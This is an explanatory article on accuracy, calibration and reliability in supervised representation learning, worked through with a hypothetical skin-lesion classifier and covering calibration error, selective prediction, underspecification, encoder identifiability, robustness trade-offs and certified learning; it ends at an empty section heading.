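# Reliability and accuracy in supervised representation learning

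## What accuracy and reliability mean for a learned representation

In supervised learning, people fit a model to examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs with the name of the object they show. Most modern supervised models first turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then compute an answer from those numbers. Models learn the first step in training instead of having people write it by hand, hence the name representation learning.

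People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test inputs whose label it predicts correctly. Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but two models with the same accuracy can behave quite differently when the photographs are blurred or come from a new camera. They may also differ in how well their confidence indicates likely mistakes. What accuracy misses is usually called reliability, though writers use that word in several different senses.

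### From a photograph to a test score

Take a hypothetical classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. A photograph $x$ enters as an array of pixel values. The encoder $f$, which makes up nearly all of the model's layers, maps it to a vector $z = f(x)$ of perhaps 512 numbers. That vector is the representation. The head, usually a single linear layer, multiplies $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds an offset $b$, and the softmax function turns the result into probabilities that sum to one:

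$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W f(x) + b\big)$$

The class with the larger probability is the predicted label $\hat{y}$. The larger probability itself is the model's confidence, $q$.

Training adjusts encoder and head together so as to lower a loss, a number that grows as the probabilities move away from the labels. For $n$ training photographs with labels $y_i$, the standard choice is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. Accuracy comes afterwards, from $N$ test photographs that played no part in training:

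$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i), \qquad \mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The loss and the accuracy are different quantities. A malignant lesion that gets a probability of 0.51 for "malignant" adds 0.67 to the sum in the loss, and one that gets 0.99 adds 0.01, but each counts as one correct answer in the accuracy. Both formulas depend on $z$ only through the head's output, so cross-entropy training affects the encoder only through the predicted probabilities.

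### Assumptions behind the score

Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly. Its measured accuracy is 90%, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way because chance affects which photographs are in the test set. Concluding that the classifier will be right nine times in ten when a clinic uses it requires considerably more assumptions.

Measuring accuracy requires correct test labels. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies for technology publish jointly, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". For a skin lesion, the accepted value might be a biopsy result or one dermatologist's opinion. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) cites annotation error rates of 0.15% for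 MNIST (handwritten digits), 6% for ImageNet (everyday photographs) and 10.12% for QuickDraw (sketches). At ImageNet's rate, 60 of the 1,000 lesion labels would be wrong. A model that matched 900 of the labels would have 840 truly correct answers if it agreed with all 60 wrong labels, and 960 if it gave the true answer in all 60 cases.

The test photographs also have to resemble the ones the clinic will take. Suppose 800 of them came from specialist skin cameras, where the model gets 95% right, and 200 from phones, where it gets 70% right. The model then gets 760 plus 140 right, the same 900 in total. A clinic that receives half its photographs from each source should expect about 82.5% accuracy from the same model. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0, 2023), a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, recommends pairing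 every accuracy figure with a realistic test set, "representative of conditions of expected use". It also suggests breaking down results by segments of the data, which would reveal the difference between skin cameras and phones in this example.

Finally, the formula gives every error the same weight. On the same test set, a model that misses 90 malignant lesions and raises 10 false alarms has the same accuracy as one that misses 10 and raises 90, even though a missed malignancy is usually more harmful than a false alarm. NIST recommends looking at false positive and false negative rates for this reason among others, and notes that some types of failure do more harm than others.

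### Competing senses of reliability

The engineering definition of reliability is the oldest in use. ISO/IEC takes it from a 2015 electrotechnical vocabulary, in which an item is reliable if it works as required, "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". According to the notes to the entry, the interval may be calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, whichever suits the item, and the conditions include stress levels, environment and maintenance. NIST adopts this wording and adds that reliability is a goal for correct operation over the whole life of a system. ISO/IEC also keeps a second definition, from information security: "consistent intended behaviour and results".

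A pump that stops has plainly failed. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in ten may be doing exactly what its buyer expected, so "as required" has no content until somebody sets a limit. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives a formal version. Let $\lambda$ be a setting of the system, $P_\lambda$ the distribution of the loss under that setting, and $\Phi$ a rule that summarises the distribution in one number, for instance its average. Then

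$$\lambda \text{ is reliable} \iff \Phi(P_\lambda) \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest value that the user will tolerate. If the loss is one for an error and zero otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the lesion classifier is unreliable at 900 out of 1,000. At $\alpha = 0.15$ it is reliable, at least on data like the test set. The same summary number can thus serve as a measure of accuracy or as a test of reliability. What the engineering sense adds is the limit and the statement of conditions.

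Machine learning researchers more often use "reliability" to mean a list of properties. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) names generalisation, calibration and robustness as the standard indicators of predictive reliability, and Corso and colleagues assess five properties of a system, including ordinary accuracy. This is broader than NIST's definition of reliability, which concerns the conditions of expected use. NIST treats robustness separately, as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances", including unplanned uses. A model that works perfectly in the clinic it was built for but fails everywhere else could be reliable by NIST's definition, but would do badly on the researchers' lists.

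Other authors call the representation itself reliable. Park, Julistiono and colleagues, in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, an extended version of their 2024 conference paper, call the representation of an input reliable if models built on it for many different tasks tend to get that input right. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Uncertainty*, calls representations reliable when they are stable, well calibrated and robust to noise and to errors in assumed structure. A representation can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. For example, an encoder that maps every photograph to the same vector is perfectly stable but useless for any task that depends on the photograph.

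As a working definition that covers most uses of the term, reliability is how dependably a representation supports correct or properly hedged predictions across a stated range of conditions. A model can often be unsure and still make properly hedged predictions, as long as its confidence reflects its uncertainty. The stated range matters just as much, because a representation can work well under one kind of difficulty and fail under another.

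Research on representations has concentrated on four such conditions, and all four can affect the lesion classifier. Its inputs may be perturbed by blur, sensor noise or a slightly different crop. Its training labels may be incomplete, either because most photographs have none (sparse labels) or because a photograph has a set of candidate diagnoses, only one of which is right (a partial label). Developers sometimes also supply structural information about which examples belong together, such as a graph that links photographs of the same patient, and some of the links may be false. Finally, the deployment data may shift, as when a hospital in another country adopts the system. Incomplete labels cause problems during training, perturbation and shift mostly cause them during use, and false structural information can enter at either stage.

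### Calibration

A hedged prediction is only useful if the hedge is accurate, and calibration is the name for that. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the textbook case: if ten predictions all carry a confidence of 0.7 and seven of them are correct, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those ten. For a single prediction the idea makes little sense, since the prediction is either right or wrong and only a confidence of zero or one could match the outcome. Calibration belongs to groups of predictions. Formally, a model has perfect calibration if, for every level of confidence $q$ that it gives,

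$$\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid q) = q$$

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from this ideal. A finite test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so in practice one sorts the predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and compares averages. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) states both steps:

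$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid q) - q\big|\Big] \;\approx\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean confidence there.

The binned estimate of calibration error can be too low or too high. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can conceal opposite errors within one bin. For example, suppose a bin holds 100 photographs. The model has confidence 0.65 on fifty of them and gets 40 right, and it has confidence 0.75 on the other fifty and gets 30 right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the estimate, although every confidence value in it is off by 0.15. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but they would also hold fewer photographs,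 which can make the estimate too high. With ten photographs in a bin, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is 0.7 will show an average gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy by chance alone.

One remedy, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns* adopts, is to increase the number of bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Such rules help, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of the version of ECE that squares the gaps is consistent without assumptions about the data. If every photograph has its own confidence value, there is only one observation at each value, so an analyst has to assume that neighbouring values behave alike to estimate how often answers are correct. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, which suggests how unsettled the matter is. An ECE figure is hard to interpret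 without its binning rule and sample size.

The formula above measures calibration only for the predicted label. Lane calls this confidence or top-label calibration, the most common form. Class-wise calibration checks the probabilities of each class separately and is stricter. Suppose that at confidence 0.8 the lesion classifier is right in 70% of its "malignant" answers and 90% of its "benign" ones, with equal numbers of each. It is right in 80% of these answers overall, so its top-label calibration at that confidence is perfect, but a doctor who reads "malignant, 0.8" sees a confidence that is too high.

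### Selective prediction and the two models

Confidence becomes most useful when somebody can act on it. In selective prediction the model answers only the inputs on which it is confident enough and leaves the rest to, say, a dermatologist. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to work from 1957 and formalise it with a score $g(x)$, often just the confidence $q$, and a threshold $\tau$. The model gives its label when $g(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers then describe it, the answered share $s$ (the literature calls it coverage) and the accuracy on what it answers:

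$$s(\tau) = \frac{\big|\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}\big|}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(\tau) = \frac{\big|\{i : \hat{y}_i = y_i,\; g(x_i) \ge \tau\}\big|}{\big|\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}\big|}$$

Suppose two lesion classifiers, A and B, each classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Model A is as likely to be wrong when its confidence is high as when it is low, so if it declines the 200 photographs it is least confident about, about 80 errors remain among the other 800. All 100 of model B's errors are among its 200 least confident answers, so if it declines those, no errors remain. The hospital still needs a dermatologist for 200 photographs in either case, but with model B it can trust the other 800 answers, at least on this test set.

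How good could such an ordering be? For a model with accuracy $a$, Rabanser and Papernot give the accuracy of a perfect ordering, one that places every correct answer ahead of every error:

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \le a \\ a/s & \text{if } s > a \end{cases}$$

With $a = 0.9$, a model with a perfect ordering can answer up to 900 photographs without a mistake. The table compares both models with this ideal, assuming that model B's errors are spread evenly across its 200 least confident answers.

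| Photographs answered | Model A | Model B | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 950 | about 90% | about 92.1% | 94.7% |
| 900 | about 90% | about 94.4% | 100% |
| 800 | about 90% | 100% | 100% |

So model B matches the ideal at 800 answers and falls short of it at 900. Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall the selective classification gap. They trace it to five sources: labels that the input does not determine, a model too limited to fit the task, errors in the ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Their ideal assumes that the input does determine the label. If two identical-looking lesions can have different diagnoses, no score will perfectly separate the errors from the correct answers.

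A model whose confidence better separates its correct predictions from its errors can still be worse calibrated. Suppose model A gives a confidence of 0.90 on every photograph and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B gives 0.99 on 800 photographs, all of which it gets right, and 0.98 on another 200, of which it gets half right. Grouping equal confidence values together, model B's ECE is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.48$, or about 0.10, which is poor. A hospital could still use model B's confidence to choose which photographs to send to a dermatologist, but it couldn't use model A's, which is the same for every photograph.

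Model B's fault is also easier to repair than model A's. An increasing function that maps 0.99 to 1.0 and 0.98 to 0.5 makes model B perfectly calibrated without changing the order of its answers. No function of model A's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because all 1,000 values are the same. The most familiar correction, temperature scaling, divides the head's outputs by a constant before the softmax. With two classes this never changes the order of the confidences; with more classes it can, but seldom by much. Earlier work had disagreed on whether such corrections help a model abstain well. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the disagreement to the type of correction, and in their experiments on synthetic, image and text data, temperature scaling improved calibration without improving the ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reaches the same conclusion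 and lists what can change the order: ensembles, non-monotone transformations, and heads that compute confidence from the features. Such heads help only if the encoder has kept information that distinguishes the likely errors.

### Which measures belong to the encoder

Accuracy, calibration error and selective accuracy are all computed from the final probabilities, so they describe the encoder and head together. The engineering definition and the properties that Corso and colleagues assess also describe both. Park and colleagues' notion and Yang's concern the encoder. This distinction matters in practice because developers often keep an encoder and replace the head when they move to a new task.

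*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) defines a representation as sufficient for a given loss if some head could use it to make the best possible decisions under that loss, whether or not the current head does. Sufficiency therefore depends on the loss. Suppose an encoder reduced each photograph to a single bit, recording whether the lesion is more likely malignant than benign. A head using that bit could reach the highest accuracy possible from the photographs, but it would have to give the same confidence to every lesion with the same bit. If its answers were also right equally often for both classes, it would be model A, whose encoder is sufficient for accuracy but useless for identifying doubtful cases. Sufficiency for cross-entropy requires more information, because the best prediction under that loss is the probability itself.

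Model A's outputs alone cannot show whether its encoder is this poor or whether the encoder is good and the head flattens the confidence. A linear probe can help distinguish the two. The researcher freezes the encoder, trains a new linear head on its representations, and checks whether that head can recover the missing information. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) ran a similar test on real images of skin lesions. The study changed the geometry of the representations through disentanglement training, which pushes different factors of an image into different parts of the vector, and then tried eight rules for scoring reliability from the representations. Seven largely failed to follow the change. The eighth, an energy-based score, showed an isolated trend that the study treats only as a hypothesis. A supervised probe could still recover the information that the rules would have needed.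 So, at least under this kind of training, a representation may contain the information a reliability estimate needs in a form that the estimator cannot use. The study does not establish whether the same is true of other architectures and training methods.

A model's behaviour is even weaker evidence about its encoder. Park and colleagues prove that different encoders can map the same input to representations that are arbitrarily far apart, even though the best heads for those encoders all make the same prediction. Rotating the representation space is the simple case, since a new head can undo the rotation. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* raises a similar concern about using learned models as measuring instruments, because the mapping from observations to the quantity of interest can change between training runs while predictive performance stays the same. Claims about a representation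 need their own evidence because they "are not ordinary claims about predictive accuracy" (*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, 2026).

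## Theory: why equal accuracy does not fix the representation

An example with two features shows that accuracy does not always determine what a model relies on. Suppose the lesion classifier's encoder reduces each photograph to two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. $u$ indicates whether the lesion has an irregular border, and $v$ indicates whether a ruler lies next to it. In the training photographs, both always match the label $y$ ($+1$ for malignant, $-1$ for benign), because the dermatologists measured only the lesions that worried them.

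A linear head computes the score $w_1u + w_2v$ and answers "malignant" when the score is positive. On the training photographs the score is just $(w_1 + w_2)y$, so every head whose weights have a positive sum is right every time. Now a clinic that uses rulers at random adopts the classifier. The border still matches the label there, but $v$ has become a fair coin. An answer is right when the score has the same sign as $y$, that is, when

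$$y(w_1u + w_2v) = w_1 + w_2\,vy > 0$$

Since $vy$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a head with $w_1 > |w_2|$ is still always right, while a head with $w_2 > |w_1|$ is right half the time. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give 100% accuracy in the new clinic, and weights of 0.49 and 0.51 give 50%.

Training does not favour either head. Cross-entropy here depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights equally, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. About half of training runs would therefore produce a head that works perfectly in the new clinic, and about half would produce one that performs at chance. The two would be indistinguishable on any test that uses photographs from the original source.

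D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure can return many predictors that score about equally well on data like the training data but behave differently in deployment. More data from the same source won't help. The developer needs photographs in which the border and the ruler indicate different labels, or some outside reason to prefer the border.

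An exact tie is rare in practice, but a near tie is almost as bad. If the ruler matched the label in 99% of the original photographs, the head that uses the border would be one percentage point more accurate. On a test set of 100 photographs, the two heads would score the same more than a third of the time.

### What supervised training determines about the encoder

The two heads at least disagree on some photographs, so the right test data would expose the difference. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* deals with the harder case that Park and colleagues' proof raised, in which different pairs of an encoder $f$ and a head $c$ give identical predictions $c(f(x))$ on essentially every input. The paper calls the set of all such pairs a fiber. Let $P$ be a property of the encoder alone, such as giving a photograph and its blurred copy the same representation.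 Then, within whatever class of pairs the developer allows,

$$P \text{ follows from the predictions} \iff P(f) = P(\tilde f) \text{ whenever } c \circ f = \tilde c \circ \tilde f$$

The proof is short. If $P$ has the same value throughout each fiber, it can be computed from any pair that gives the observed predictions. If two pairs in one fiber differ in $P$, they still give the same predictions, so no rule that uses only the predictions can be right about both. This result is hardly more than a careful definition, and the paper presents it as an instance of a general principle about identification. It is useful because many familiar properties vary within a fiber.

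They fail because of a simple construction. Take any encoder and append some further information $q(x)$ to its representation, then extend the head so that the new part has no effect:

$$f^q(x) = \big(f(x), q(x)\big), \qquad c^q(z, r) = c(z)$$

For the lesion classifier, $q$ could be the type of camera. Appending it to the representation leaves every prediction unchanged, so the accuracy, calibration error and selective accuracy also stay the same. But the representation is now larger than necessary and reveals the camera. So if the allowed class includes the enlarged pair, we cannot tell from the predictions whether a representation is compact, stable under a change of camera, or free of irrelevant information. On OfficeHome, a collection of object images from several domains, appending the domain raised a probe's accuracy at recognising the domain from 66.7% to 100% without changing any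 predictions. This result follows from the algebra, and the paper presents it only as an illustration.

The conclusion depends on the condition about the allowed class. If the developer allows only injective heads, which never give the same output for two different representations, then the encoder is unaffected by blur exactly when the predictions are unaffected, and testing the predictions is enough. A linear head that turns 512 numbers into two scores cannot be injective on the whole space, though it might be on the representations that occur. Architectures and training objectives can also exclude the enlarged pairs. If nothing excludes them, somebody has to examine the representation directly.

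Encoders in practice do not have a camera label attached to them, so the paper also reports experiments on ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the label is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land) is a distraction. It compares standard training with four objectives that shape the representation, with the settings of each chosen to match standard training in accuracy and loss on validation data. The table gives averages over ten runs. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a model handles worst, the background probe is a linear probe for the background, and effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary.

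| Training objective | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background probe | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Invariance to image changes | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

Test accuracy differs by little more than a point, while effective rank differs by a factor of about 20. The predictors are not identical, so this is evidence about models with similar accuracy, not about a single fiber. The two bottlenecks removed some information about the background, but there is no sign that this improved worst-group accuracy. The differences in worst-group accuracy are too small to rank the objectives, because repeated runs of the same objective vary so much. With standard training, the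 standard deviation across runs was 1.4 points for test accuracy and 11.7 points for worst-group accuracy. Only the random seed changed between these runs, and the spread looks much like the underspecification in the ruler example.

### Consistency across runs and alignment with the truth

If training determined as little about the encoder as the enlarged pairs suggest, separate runs ought to give unrelated representations. In practice they often resemble each other. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, try to explain this resemblance, and they separate two ideas that earlier work tended to run together. Statistical identifiability means that different runs arrive at the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches some real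 but unobserved factors behind the data. If $f$ and $f'$ are encoders from any two runs that reach the lowest possible expected loss, and $s(x)$ stands for the true factors, the two conditions are

$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|h \circ f - s\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $h$ is some transformation from an agreed family and the norm is the largest distance over essentially all inputs.

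For the last layer of a classifier, statistical identifiability goes back to a 2021 theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma, which Nelson and colleagues restate in their own framework. Suppose two runs assign the same probabilities to every class on every input. The log of the ratio between two class probabilities is, apart from a constant, the difference between two rows of the head's weight matrix multiplied by the representation. If the representation has $D$ dimensions and $D$ such differences are linearly independent, they form the rows of invertible matrices $M$ and $M'$ for the two runs. Then, up to constants, $M f(x) = M' f'(x)$ and therefore $f(x) = M^{-1}M'f'(x)$, so the two representations differ only by a linear transformation.

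The theorem is consistent with the fiber criterion because it requires $D$ independent differences. A head that gives an appended coordinate zero weight has no difference in that direction, so the theorem excludes exactly the problematic pairs. The requirement is also demanding, since determining 512 numbers takes at least 513 classes. A network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet can meet it, but the lesion classifier, with two classes, has only one such difference, so its predictions fix one direction of the representation and leave the other 511 undetermined.

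Nelson and colleagues' own theorem covers earlier layers, whose representations pass through a nonlinear network $g$ before they reach the output. It assumes that all the best solutions give the same outputs and that $g$ stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1 + \delta$. The representations from two runs then agree up to rotation, reflection and translation, with an error of at most

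$$\varepsilon = C\sqrt{2\delta + \delta^2}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the model. To prove this, they go from one run's representation up to the shared output and back down into the other run's representation. That round trip nearly preserves distances, and known results in geometry show that a map which nearly preserves distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly. The bound loosens quickly, though. The square root is about 0.14 when $\delta$ is 0.01 and already 0.46 when $\delta$ is 0.1.

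Like the last-layer result, this one assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited data. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on distortion is hard to check in real networks, so they tested its consequences instead. In small autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their inputs, limiting the distortion brought separate runs closer together. The representations of two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, were clearly related but far from identical. Their average mismatch was 38.2% of the width of the representation space when only a reordering of coordinates was allowed, and 20.6% after the best rotation and rescaling.

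Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that they are correct. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression on data that are not linear. For instance, if the data follow $y = x^2$ with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, every run with enough data gives the line $x - 1/6$. At $x = 3$ the line gives about 2.8, but the true value is 9. In the same way, a hundred training runs could all learn to rely on the ruler, and their agreement would make the mistake look more convincing.

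Aligning a representation with the true factors requires assumptions about how the data arise. Nelson and colleagues' third theorem applies when independent, non-Gaussian factors generate the observations through a smooth map that nearly preserves distances, and an autoencoder reconstructs the observations perfectly. Independent component analysis then rotates the autoencoder's representation until its coordinates are as independent as possible, which approximately recovers the factors up to order and sign. The theorem does not apply to a classifier, because a classifier does not reconstruct its input.

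In cell microscopy, the method made a genetic change easier to detect in images from experimental plates the classifier had not seen. For the gene EIF3H, the probability of ranking an altered sample above an unaltered one rose from 0.682 to 0.749. Rescaling the representation without the rotation gave 0.724, so the search for independent factors accounts for less than half of the gain.

### When the more accurate classifier is less robust

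In the ruler example, choosing the border does not reduce accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in some other cases, robustness to adversarial perturbations does reduce accuracy. These perturbations are small changes to the input, chosen to cause errors.

In one instance of their construction, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise, and 900 weak features are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.1y$ and variance 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature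 alone.

An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 0.2 can turn the mean of each weak feature from $0.1y$ into $-0.1y$. The average of the weak features is then centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so its accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature moves from $\pm1$ to $\pm0.8$ at worst, so its sign and its 95% accuracy don't change.

A classifier that uses the weak features optimally is perfectly calibrated on the original data, but on a typical shifted input it assigns the correct label a probability of about 1 in 65 million. Selective prediction would not filter out these errors, because the classifier makes them with near-total confidence.

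A cleverer classifier cannot escape the conflict. Consider inputs where the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features look like the other. Without an adversary these arise only when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, and the right answer is to follow the weak ones. Under attack, the shifted weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite class, so inputs of this kind make up 95% of the total and the right answer is to follow the strong feature. Any classifier that follows the strong feature on some share of these inputs thus adds 0.05 times that share to its ordinary error and 0.95 times that share to its accuracy under attack. On the remaining inputs the exchange is worse. For any classifier, therefore,

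$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \text{ordinary error}$$

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. At 95% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

The shift needed to reverse a classifier's predictions can be very small. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives a version with $d$ weak features of mean $10y/\sqrt{d}$. Classifying by their average is then close to 100% accurate for any $d$, and shifting each feature by $20/\sqrt{d}$ reverses the predictions. That shift is 0.67 for 900 features and 0.02 for a million, so inputs with many weakly informative parts, which may include photographs, are especially vulnerable to small shifts.

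Tsipras and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones, and they link this to a similar trade-off in trained models. How general the conflict is depends on the data distribution and the size of the attack. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it without losing accuracy. If the adversary could shift features by only 0.05, the average of the weak features would still be right 93.3% of the time. More generally, if inputs with different labels always lie more than $2r$ apart, giving each input the label of the nearest unperturbed input is perfectly accurate under any perturbation smaller than $r$. The conflict above arises because the two classes overlap once an adversary can move the weak features. Photographs of different objects usually differ by far more than an invisible change, so the difficulty there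 may be learning such a rule from limited data rather than any conflict between accuracy and robustness.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a different version of this reply. It attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in one environment and fail in another, and recommends features that cause the label, since these stay predictive when the environment changes. This explanation fits the ruler better than the 900 weak features, which are good evidence about the label and fail because of an adversary rather than a new clinic. The proposal also does not recover the accuracy that a model loses in the original environment when it gives up a useful shortcut. It aims instead for accuracy across environments, which may well be a better goal for a hospital.

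### Predictions with a guarantee of correctness

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a learner can also decline to choose between them. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes a "robustly reliable" learner that either abstains on an input or gives a label and a radius. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the input has been moved by less than that radius and the true labelling rule belongs to the class of rules that the learner considers. The second condition is called realizability. The more common guarantee, certified robustness, is only that a prediction will not change under perturbations up to some size. A model that labels every photograph "benign" satisfies it for perturbations of any size, even though the model misses every melanoma.

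Such a learner can be built by collecting every rule in the class that makes no errors on the training data. Realizability ensures that the true rule is among them, so the learner can certify an answer whenever all of these rules agree on it. If two of them disagree, either could be the true one and no learner could guarantee an answer, so this method certifies as much as any method can. If the goal is to give the input's label before anyone tampered with it, the radius is the largest distance within which the rules all agree on one label.

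Suppose a lesion is malignant whenever its diameter reaches some unknown threshold, and the training data contain benign lesions up to 3 mm and malignant ones from 7 mm. Any threshold above 3 mm and up to 7 mm fits the data. The learner certifies "malignant" for a lesion of 8.5 mm, with a radius of 1.5 mm, and abstains at 5 mm. In the ruler example, the same learner would answer only when border and ruler agree, so in the new clinic it would answer 50% of cases, all correctly.

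Because the guarantee applies to individual inputs, it survives any distribution shift that leaves the true labelling rule unchanged. What changes is how often the learner can answer. Balcan and colleagues show that, with enough training data, the certified share on the new distribution averages at least

$$1 - \Theta\varepsilon - \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that the developer can reduce by collecting more data. The coefficient $\Theta$ measures how much rules can disagree on the new distribution when they nearly match the true rule on the training distribution. In the ruler example, rules that match perfectly in training disagree on half of the new photographs, so $\Theta$ equals $1/(2\varepsilon)$. The guaranteed share therefore cannot exceed one half, however many more photographs the developer collects from the training distribution.

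Realizability is a strong assumption, and it fails if two identical-looking lesions can have different diagnoses. Balcan and colleagues also treat the case in which no rule is perfect, but a certified answer then means only that every rule with training error below a chosen limit agrees on it. Modern networks have the opposite problem of being too flexible. If a class of rules can fit either label at any new input, some of its rules will disagree at every input outside the training set, so the learner will certify nothing new. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to apply their method efficiently to neural networks.

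In *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, Blum and Nguyen (2026) extend the approach to regression, where the answer is a number. They certify a range of values and protect against corrupted training data instead of perturbed test inputs. They assume that at most $b$ training examples are corrupt, that the rest are exactly right, and that the true function changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If an example with value $y_i$ at distance $d_i$ from the test point is uncorrupted, the answer must therefore lie between $y_i - Kd_i$ and $y_i + Kd_i$.

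Their example has three training values, 10, $-10$ and 0, at distances 1, 1 and 10 from the test point, with $K = 1$ and at most one corrupt example. The three intervals are $[9, 11]$, $[-11, -9]$ and $[-10, 10]$. The values 10 and $-10$ cannot both be right, because the two points are at most 2 apart. Dropping the example with value $-10$ leaves $[9, 10]$, and dropping the one with value 10 leaves $[-10, -9]$. The answer must lie in one of these two ranges, so the average of the three training values, zero, is wrong.

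Trying every set of corrupt examples would take far too long on a large dataset. Blum and Nguyen instead build a graph that connects each pair of contradictory examples, then look for the smallest set that includes at least one example from every pair. The graph's special structure makes this search fast, and the whole computation takes time at most proportional to $n^2 + b^4$ for $n$ training examples. The method assumes exact values, which is the main obstacle to using it on ordinary measurements, since nearly all of them contain some noise. Blum and Nguyen list bounded errors as an open problem.

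### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that adopts the lesion classifier usually has many new photographs but few confirmed diagnoses, so it would like to estimate the classifier's accuracy from the photographs alone. The same argument that limits what a reliable learner can certify shows that this is impossible without further assumptions.

Suppose two clinics have identical sets of photographs, and border and ruler conflict in half of them. The diagnosis always follows the border in one clinic and the ruler in the other. Both rules are consistent with the training data, where the two features never conflicted. The head that uses the border has 100% accuracy in the first clinic and 50% in the second. But any method that uses only the training data and the new photographs must give the same accuracy estimate for both clinics, because its inputs are the same. That estimate is off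 by at least 25 percentage points in at least one clinic. In general, if two rules fit the training data perfectly and disagree on a share $m$ of the new inputs, any estimate of either rule's accuracy has a worst-case error of at least $m/2$.

Assuming that the relation between photograph and diagnosis has stayed the same is not enough to avoid this problem. Each clinic follows a rule that already held in training, but the training photographs fit both rules. The assumption does help if every kind of photograph in the new clinic also appeared in training, because the hospital can then reweight the original test results to match the new mix. The hospital could instead assume that the model's confidence is still calibrated, in which case the average confidence equals the accuracy by definition. Without labels, the hospital can partly check whether the new photographs resemble the old ones,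 but not whether the diagnoses still follow the same rule or whether the confidence is still calibrated. A single confirmed diagnosis for a lesion with an irregular border and no ruler would distinguish the two clinics.

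## Experiments that perturb the inputs

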